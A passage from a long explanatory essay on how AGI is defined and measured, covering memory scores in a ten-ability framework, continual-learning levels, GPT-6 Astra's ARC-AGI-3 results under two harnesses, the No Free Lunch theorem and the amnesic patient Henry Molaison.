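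Because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. This gives the system without memory a geometric mean of 25 per cent. If the replacement were 1 per cent of full marks, the geometric mean would be 63 per cent, although a tester could hardly tell the two scores apart. Fourati also considers a model identical to GPT-5 except for a memory score of 30 per cent. Its ordinary average would be 61 instead of 58 (the figure from the first version), but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

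Fourati supports this measure by noting that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason a percentage on one test should match one on another.

The stricter rules also give an awkward result for people. A profoundly deaf adult might score zero for auditory processing, and both the geometric mean and the minimum would then give that person a zero for general intelligence. So if a zero for memory is worse than a zero for hearing, the reason must have something to do with memory itself. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, and so criticises the equal weights. One good reason to treat memory differently is that much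 of people's work depends on what they have learned on the job. The office system could score full marks in the other nine abilities and still keep no information about its clients from one day to the next.

Forecasts of AGI based on this score depend heavily on progress in memory, because a system with a zero for storage cannot score above 90. Adam Khoja, one of the 32 co-authors, gives a 50 per cent chance that some system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott argue that most of the remaining work is ordinary research and engineering, and Khoja has since written that newer models made him more confident in the forecast. *Continual Learning* argues instead that nobody can extrapolate from a score that has stayed at zero. But two models are very few to base a trend on, and a forecaster could also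 look at progress on memory outside this battery.

### Long contexts, retrieval and notes

One way to give a model lasting memory would be to keep training it while people use it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A model's knowledge is spread across its weights, so changing them to add something new can overwrite something old. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately, while the neocortex changes more slowly. Continual learning, building on existing knowledge over time without losing it, remains unsolved for systems that store everything in their weights.

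Developers mostly work around models' lack of lasting memory. They can give a model a very long context. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, could take in about two million words and word fragments, or roughly 25 novels, which is enough for a good deal of background about a company. Developers can also use retrieval, or have the software around the model save notes about past conversations, as Anthropic does with its Claude models.

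Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions" because they use a system's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. They argue that these methods create an illusion of generality. Long contexts take a lot of computation to process, can overload the model's attention and do not scale to tasks that build on weeks of experience. Retrieval is good for finding facts, but in their view it hides the system's lack of a memory that grows with experience. Transformer compares a model that relies on stored notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

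This criticism is convincing where a workaround fails. An experienced bookkeeper may notice that an invoice looks wrong without being able to say why, and that kind of skill is hard to put in a note. But the office system can easily look up which client writes the month before the day. When a workaround succeeds like this, "illusion" seems the wrong word, since people also depend on diaries and filing cabinets to do real work.

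Researchers disagree about how far these methods can go. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks human-level learning requires much more. In his view, a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the new information without overwriting the old.

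Google has experimented with models whose weights do change in use. Its Titans design adds a small memory module that updates itself when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Another design, Nested Learning, lets some layers of the model change quickly and others slowly. Its test model forgot less than standard ones, but it was tiny by current standards, and Google did not test whether it could learn new skills in real-world settings.

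### Does it matter where a system stores what it learns?

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues count a system as learning regardless of whether it keeps the information in its context, an external store or its weights. They distinguish frozen systems from three levels of continual learning (CL). The invoice example shows how the levels differ.

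| Level | What changes | What happens with the client's date format |
|---|---|---|
| CL0, frozen | Nothing | The system has to work it out again for every invoice |
| CL1, in-context | The context, until the session ends | It reads the rest of the batch correctly but starts again next month |
| CL2, storage-based | A store that lasts across sessions, such as a file of notes | It looks up the format next month |
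| CL3, parameter-based | The weights or other parameters | It reads next month's dates correctly without looking anything up |

"Frozen" has a stricter meaning here than usual, because a chatbot that can refer back to the start of a conversation is already at CL1, even if its weights never change.

Let z stand for everything a system carries forward, including its context, notes and weights, and let p(· | z, x) be the probabilities of its possible outputs for an input x. In a frozen system z is always the same, so the same input always gives the same probabilities. At the other levels, experience changes z and can therefore change the probabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out new releases and one-off fine-tuning because a person decides to make those changes, rather than the system adapting automatically to its experiences.

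Many products have reached CL2. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention chatbots that remember their users and agents that edit their own files or load saved instructions for particular jobs. Keeping information outside the weights can make a large difference even within one task. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the same model scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on a test of unfamiliar games, depending on whether its harness kept its reasoning from one move to the next.

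A higher level on the scale does not mean better learning. A file with one date format is enough for CL2, and a system at CL3 might get worse with experience, for example by becoming good at one kind of work and losing its ability to do others. Two copies of a product may also develop differently in different offices, and after a year the score testers gave the product at release might not fit either one.

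Storing information is also different from learning from it. According to *Continual Learning*, a system could master reading from and writing to an external memory without adapting to a changing world. Most of the storage tests in *A Definition of AGI* are about recall. The tests of procedures come closest to testing a skill, but a system could probably pass them with a written list of steps. If testers allowed it to use its notes, a well-organised CL2 system might earn most of the ten points without getting better at any kind of work.

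### Do human tests measure the same things in machines?

Psychologists design tests for people and check them on a particular population. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a score may not mean the same thing outside that population, and that treating an AI's results as strong evidence of human-like traits is a mistake. A test carries over to a new group only if it has measurement invariance, which means that the underlying trait relates to the score in the same way in both groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that psychologists check this thoroughly even when they take a test from one group of people to another.

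A person who can repeat fifty digits after hearing them once, for example, has an extraordinary memory or has trained very hard. A language model can do it because all fifty digits are still in its context, so its success is only weak evidence of how well it would remember anything else.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept the objection. They acknowledge that reasoning tests, which are good predictors of people's performance on other mental tests, may not be for AI systems. They therefore give reasoning the same weight as every other ability and do not treat it as a measure of overall intelligence. They also recommend rewording questions, in case developers have trained a model on the originals. *Continual Learning* defends the approach more broadly, suggesting that neural networks are similar enough to the brain in their complexity for the methods of psychology to be useful in studying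 them.

These replies address the error of inferring general intelligence from one high score, but they do not show that these ten abilities are the right ones for a machine. Psychologists identified the broad abilities by finding which test scores correlate in people. If different scores correlate in machines, a machine's abilities may divide differently. The memory tests are less vulnerable to this problem, because it is useful to know whether a system can still reproduce a phone number two days later, even if the result predicts nothing else.

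### How Google DeepMind treats learning

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework in 2026 that also has ten parts but divides the mind differently. Its faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. General knowledge comes under memory. Speed is not a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

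Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. They propose giving a large sample of adults the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions and tools, and reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. They say the tasks should be private so that developers cannot train models on them. So far the framework is a plan, and its example profiles are of hypothetical systems.

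The result is a profile with no total score, so no averaging rule is needed. But they think a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This is much like judging a system by its lowest score, and the system without memory would fail.

Burnell and colleagues give learning a larger place than *A Definition of AGI* does, treating it as a separate faculty that includes forming new concepts and picking up new languages. They judge memory by how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately. Memory also covers remembering to do something at the right moment and forgetting outdated information. *A Definition of AGI* has no separate category for learning. Apart from the ten points for storage, it gives one point for adaptation, which it measures with a card-sorting test. The system has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback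 on its choices, and then notice when the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 scored zero on this test as well.

The two frameworks could lead to opposite conclusions about a system that relies on notes. Burnell and colleagues would test it with its built-in tools switched on, though they admit that this can defeat the purpose of a test. For example, a system that looks up historical events online shows only that it can search. If the office system saved its clients' preferences in a built-in file and read the file every morning, it might remember them better than most people would in DeepMind's tests. But if the testers for *A Definition of AGI* counted the file as an external tool, they would switch it off and the system would score zero.

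## GPT-6 Astra: the claim that AGI had arrived, and a test of learning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about a year after GPT-5. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

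Neither man gave a definition of AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and expected most people to place the threshold at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one. The closest he came to a criterion was computer use, which he considered a possible start of the AGI era, according to Fortune (2026). A model that can work with a screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle use any program that a person can, whereas earlier models needed a specially written connection to each program. Treating computer use as the start of AGI is a version of the capability criterion.

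Huang's post is weaker evidence. It was his second such announcement of the year, and in the first he cited the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, 2026). He also had a commercial interest. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's post mentioned Astra had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips.

OpenAI's charter officially defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but Business Standard notes that the launch materials did not formally claim to have met that definition. The evidence on breadth was mixed. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 points on a broad index, the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch AI's index put Astra first with 166 points, against 162 for Sol. Both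 indices rank models against one another, whereas the charter's definition requires a comparison with human workers.

Even people who agreed that AGI had arrived could mean something modest by it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* treated Astra as the start of "competent AGI", the first of the consultancy's own stages of AGI. A system at that stage works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, so by most definitions it would be narrow.

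### Comparing Astra with older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The society's paper, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), begins by noting that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

Astra's results on recent benchmarks included 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer; and, with tools allowed, 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

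There was less evidence on the older proposals. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. In the Lovelace Test, it has to produce something its designers cannot explain from its design. The AGI Society had evidence on both tests only from earlier GPT models. Its survey of proposals also includes an employment test based on ordinary human jobs and the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Astra could not attempt the coffee test without a robot body. The survey also includes a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

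The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it.

Of the tests Astra had taken, people cited ARC-AGI-3 most in the argument over AGI. It is also unusual in being based on a worked-out definition of intelligence.

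### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, set out the definition in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system uses its built-in knowledge and experience to gain new skills.

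His formula has four main ingredients. The first is the value of reaching a given level of skill at a task, which is up to the examiner. The second is generalisation difficulty, or how far the situations in the test differ from those the system practised on. The third is priors, the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts practising, and the fourth is experience, the relevant information it receives during practice. In simplified form:

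intelligence = average over tasks of [value × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The full version also averages over the different courses of training a system might go through. Chollet defines the last three ingredients in terms of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors, for example, are the share of that program that the system effectively has from the start. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

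An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. Two systems learn the same new card game and end up playing it equally well, and the examiner gives that skill a value of 1. System A plays a few dozen games and then faces many situations it has never met, while System B plays ten million and finds almost nothing new in the test.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.05 |
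| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Score | 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 | 0.05 ÷ 1 = 0.05 |

System A scores twenty times as high as System B, although a spectator watching them play cards could not tell them apart. Unlimited practice lowers System B's score in two ways. It adds to the experience in the denominator, and it makes the test easier, which lowers the numerator. Each copy of AlphaZero would lose credit for the same reason. A program whose developers wrote expert knowledge into it would have high priors instead.

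This is a version of the learning criterion. Its obvious drawback is that a company that needs bookkeeping will care much more about how well the system does it than about how many ledgers it needed to learn from. Because the definition is about the process of learning, it is also unclear how to apply it to a system that has finished learning.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs Chollet's tests, uses the idea to define AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

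### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 handmade, turn-based games. Players are shown which actions are available but have to work out what the actions do and what the goal is. In one game, one action turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the goal is to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the screen. The games use no language or cultural knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and shapes. Each public game has six to ten levels, and later levels often add something new, so players have to build on what they learned earlier.

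The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a single level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1 per cent for that level, because the ratio is squared, which heavily penalises trial and error. Later levels carry more weight. Only actions that change the state of the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

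*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study that ARC Prize ran with 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco to find out how many actions people need to solve a game. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved. They saw each game only once, and nobody told them that the study had anything to do with AI.

The human standard was originally the second-best player of each game. ARC Prize later switched to the median player on each level, partly because one lucky early choice could decide who came second. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent, so that very efficient play on some levels can make up for poor play on others. These changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

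ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two participants solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. In the published results for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts ended in a complete solution, or about 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried one of the hardest did. The median number of actions comes only from players who completed the level, so matching it means matching the people who succeeded.

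### From below 1 per cent to 100 in eight months

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, no leading model scored as much as 1 per cent.

| When (2026) | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
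| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The October and November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness used for each. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, close to Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, so the later scores probably come from similar setups too.

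The spring models often noticed what an action did but failed to work out what it was for, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 recordings. Opus 4.7 discovered early on that one action turned a bucket and another dipped it, but it never connected the two. Both models also mistook new games for ones they knew from their training data, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that did not apply.

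Sometimes a model got through a level without having learned the game. In one case Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that clicking teleported its character. That level could be finished despite this error, but the second required pushing shapes into place, and the model kept using the same theory and never recovered. This is why later levels count for so much in the scoring.

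Astra rarely had this problem. ARC Prize found that, with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Since the typical participant finished fewer than half of the public games, Astra was almost certainly better at this test than the typical untrained adult. The leading models tended either to miss how a game worked or, once they had grasped it, to play about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

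Some good models still lag on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent in October on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which a model infers a rule from a few worked examples, but only 5.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. These models seem to be much better at inferring a rule from given examples than at deciding what to try in order to discover one.

### What the two harnesses let Astra keep

A language model plays each game through a long series of requests, and the harness determines what the model keeps from earlier requests. The Standard harness gives Astra all the information it needs to solve the game, but Astra keeps only the earlier thinking that it chose to write down in its notes.

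The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders cannot read. When a game runs long, it condenses the earlier part so that the model can keep using it. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9 per cent instead of 62.7, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

Astra's score depended more on what it could retain than on its reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent under the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort under the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights this comparison, as well as a misleading one that circulated after the launch. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which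 had used the Standard harness. Astra's score under that harness was 62.7 per cent.

The Provider Adapter harness preserves reasoning that Astra has done itself and contains no hints about the games, so its use does not mean that the harness solved them. ARC Prize had originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because developers can build their own understanding of a task into one, which can make scores very misleading. The Decoder reports that researchers working with Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness made for a particular game, and it scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

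People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison between Astra and the participants in San Francisco. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all face the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, though it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

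Harnesses make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved between July and September. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If that harness included no help specific to the games, part of the apparent leap to Astra came from better ways of storing information, which an older model could also have used.

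Critics also accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. The company changed several published figures after the launch, and a draft for journalists had given Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6 per cent. This is a reason for caution about the results OpenAI measured itself, but less so about the ARC-AGI-3 score, because ARC Prize ran its own tests. It reports 98.6 per cent for Astra at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9 per cent two settings below that.

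### Learning a game with fixed weights

Astra's weights did not change during a game. It began each game with no information about the rules or the goal, yet by the last level it was playing more efficiently than most of the people who got that far. So a model with frozen weights can still learn something substantial in use. This is in-task adaptation on a much larger scale than working out a client's date format.

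Astra's notes show some of what it learned. ARC Prize describes a compact shorthand that Astra made up as it played. In one game, the notes recorded the length of each moving part, the position of its control, and the order in which to extend and retract the parts. In a separate experiment, with a harness that let it run its own code, Astra faced a maze patrolled by guards. It first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' movements, and it checked the predictions against what happened.

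ARC Prize describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning, but those lessons only have to last until the end of the game. The test does not cover lasting memory, for which GPT-5 scored zero. The human study did not cover it either, because participants played each game only once.

Ben Thompson, who interviewed Brockman for Stratechery, suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that it is a detail whether memories are stored in the weights or in a "scratchpad" of written notes. He thinks what matters is whether the system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and he was surprised by how well written notes had worked. ARC-AGI-3 partly supports his view, since Astra learned new games without any change to its weights. But it doesn't show whether the system would remember needs that a user had explained months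 earlier.

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 55 points under the same harness, while the score on Artificial Analysis' broad index did not change. A model can evidently become much better at picking up unfamiliar tasks without improving on average at familiar ones. The step between the two models is therefore large by the learning criterion but almost nil by the capability criterion, if that index is used to measure present capability.

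### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Much real work is different. A bookkeeper who asks a client about a strange invoice may get one answer on Monday and another on Tuesday, and she has to judge for herself when the matter is settled.

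Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the games would not show that AGI had arrived, but that as long as they remained unsolved, people could be confident it had not. He said this while models were still failing, so the goalposts were not moved after one had scored. By this logic, the low scores in the spring were strong evidence against AGI by ARC Prize's definition, and the high scores in the autumn only removed that evidence. The definition requires the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, and 135 puzzle games cover only a small sample of those skills. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, likewise told Information Age that the test measures one specific part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

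The test also differs from Chollet's own formula. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes during a game, which is a reasonable measure of experience with that game, but not what a model has already learned in training. A developer could have a model practise on thousands of home-made games in a similar style, which would make the real test less novel. By Chollet's definition, such a model would deserve less credit for the same score, because it would have higher priors and face a lower generalisation difficulty. OpenAI has published too little about Astra's training for outsiders to work out how large this effect might be.

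People also bring a great deal of prior experience to the games, including years of handling objects and, for many, playing video games. This is true even though ARC Prize did not select participants for experience with puzzles. So the comparison shows that Astra needed less experience within each game than people did, but not which learned more efficiently overall.

Chollet took the result seriously. In his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he had argued that training models on ever more data had stopped producing real gains in generalisation. In April 2026 he said that any rapid rise in scores on the new test would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's launch he said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI, according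 to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with him, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize is now considering possibilities for its next tests to measure, such as open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Its definition of AGI doesn't mention either. A system could fully meet that definition by learning every human skill as quickly as people do, without ever becoming a faster learner.

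## Human beings, and a patient who could not form lasting memories

Almost everyone who defines AGI treats human beings as the standard example of general intelligence, so one way to test a definition is to apply it to people. If it excludes most of them, it probably describes something other than general intelligence. But this test assumes that people have general intelligence, which some AI researchers deny.

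### The claim that people are specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human beings are specialists who mistake their own range for generality. In their view, evolution gave people the skills they needed to survive in the physical world, and people then defined "general" to match those skills. Crossing a crowded room feels easier than playing chess, but engineers found chess much easier to automate. How easy a task feels seems to depend on whether our ancestors needed to do it, rather than on how simple it is.

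Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They add that some animals are good at things people can hardly do, such as finding their way by echoes.

The chess example, however, concerns performance rather than breadth. It shows that people are far from the best possible players, but the program that beats Carlsen cannot discuss the game. Echolocation is better evidence of a gap in human range, although some blind people learn a rough version of it.

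Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the objection as the claim that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They reply that no actual brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

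Hassabis's standard seems too generous. With unlimited paper and patience, a person could work through a chess program by hand and beat Carlsen without understanding the moves, much as Searle imagined answering questions in Chinese. But this objection would also rule out laptops, which have finite memory and which people still reasonably call general-purpose computers.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

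Goldfeder and colleagues also use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that no system could be truly general. The name covers several related results that David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, some with William Macready.

Suppose a learner sees that the first four lamps in a row of five are on, off, on, off, and has to guess whether the fifth is on or off. Exactly two of the 32 possible rows start this way, one ending in "on" and the other in "off". If all 32 rows are equally likely, both guesses are equally good, even though most people would say "on". The same holds for any other first four lamps, so no method of guessing is better than any other on average.

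The theorem extends this to learning in general. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner is right about 50 per cent of the time on cases it has not seen. A method that does better than chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system could meet a definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They also argue that a system with limited energy should concentrate on a finite set of tasks, because dividing the energy among infinitely many would leave almost nothing for each. They would expect a single AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to do each job worse than a specialist, unless it had specialised parts.

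The theorem is sound, but its conclusion depends on treating every possible problem as equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under this assumption, what a learner has already seen is no evidence about what comes next. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, but in the real world, lamps that go on, off, on, off are probably following a pattern.

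Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print "on, off" a thousand times, but most random sequences have no such shortcut. For a random string of n zeros and ones, the chance that some program is at least k digits shorter than the string is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ. The chance of saving at least 21 digits is therefore less than one in a million, however long the string is. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues could compress most of the real datasets they tried.

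In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert warns that showing the real world favours some problems over others does not establish which method to use, because the method also has to suit the problems that do occur. Goldblum and colleagues have some evidence that neural networks suit these problems. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, arranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned to make useful predictions. Even untrained language models, with random weights, favoured simple sequences over complicated ones.

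A similar answer applies to the version of the theorem that Goldfeder and colleagues cite, which is about searching for the best option. A hiker in fog can find high ground by walking uphill because neighbouring points usually have similar heights. If someone shuffled the heights at random, walking uphill would be no better than wandering. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, search methods perform equally well on average only if the set also contains every such shuffling of each problem. They think real-world problems are unlikely to meet this condition.

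The argument about energy is weaker still, because tasks overlap. Someone who learns arithmetic does not have to learn it again for invoices, recipes and carpentry. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that training on several tasks can also make a system worse at some of them, but we need experiments to find out how often this happens, because it does not follow from the theorem.

### General over the tasks the world presents

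"General" can therefore mean general across the tasks that arise in the world, not across every logically possible task. People are highly general in this sense. They learn languages, trades, sports and sciences that did not exist when human brains evolved.

Accepting this reply means accepting that generality is always relative to some set of tasks. The choice of set also favours people, because employers mostly create jobs that people can do. If dolphins chose the tasks, they would include echolocation, and people would look narrower. No set is neutral, so anyone who calls a system general should say which tasks they have in mind.

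Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to drop the word and aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This is a version of the learning criterion. They acknowledge that it is close to Chollet's definition, but they don't want human performance as the benchmark.

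But the No Free Lunch theorem is about learning, so it is at least as much of a problem for adaptability as for generality. No system can adapt quickly to every possible task. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only tasks that have some utility, though they leave "utility" undefined. The same restriction would solve the problem for generality. Their proposal also requires more breadth than most definitions of AGI, since a system must be able to surpass people at anything they do. Much of the dispute is about a word, but their point that no fixed list of skills can capture the ability to acquire new ones is substantive.

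### Definitions that most people would fail

Others make almost the opposite complaint, that definitions of AGI demand more than most people can do. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”*, an essay against using the term, notes that if human-level means best at everything, no human has human-level intelligence. In the comments, a physics graduate from a leading research university was not confident of passing one test that the forecasting site Metaculus had adopted for parity between humans and machines.

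Even modest requirements exclude many people when a definition combines them. Suppose a general intelligence must score at least as well as the median person on each of ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (½ to the tenth power) would pass. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of abilities, and scores that follow a bell curve, only about one person in eleven would pass.

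Definitions based on work are even stricter. No individual could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because nobody is better at surgery, welding, law and teaching than the people who do those jobs.

Such a high standard makes sense for forecasting unemployment. A person can fill only one or two jobs at a time, whereas a company could run copies of the same AI in thousands of different ones, so a forecaster needs to know how the system compares with the whole workforce. But the definition marks the point at which AI would have a certain economic effect, and a system that falls short of it may still be generally intelligent, as an ordinary person is.

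Ordinary people do better under the learning criterion. Few adults can audit a company's accounts, but many could learn to. Still, most people could probably not become research mathematicians however long they trained. A fairer test would compare a system with typical people after both had received the same training. This ability to learn may be what makes people general, and one man's medical history shows what happens when a person loses much of it.

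### The operation on Henry Molaison

Henry Molaison, whom the medical literature calls H.M., had severe epilepsy from his teens. By 27 he could no longer work, despite large doses of medication. On 1 September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, call the operation "frankly experimental".

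Molaison's seizures became less severe, but he could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. Ten months after his family moved to a house on the same street, he still hadn't learned the address. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting faster. Half an hour after eating lunch with Brenda Milner, the psychologist who studied him, he couldn't remember having eaten. When she tested him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953.

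His scores on intelligence tests did not fall, however. The table gives his IQ and his memory quotient, a separate score for which 100 is also about average. The 1962 figures come from Milner, Corkin and Teuber's *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (1968), and the last two from *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*.

| When | IQ | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|
| August 1953, before the operation | 104 | |
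| April 1955 | 112 | 67 |
| 1962 | 118 | 64 |
| Age 44 | 116 | |
| Age 71–72 | 112 | |

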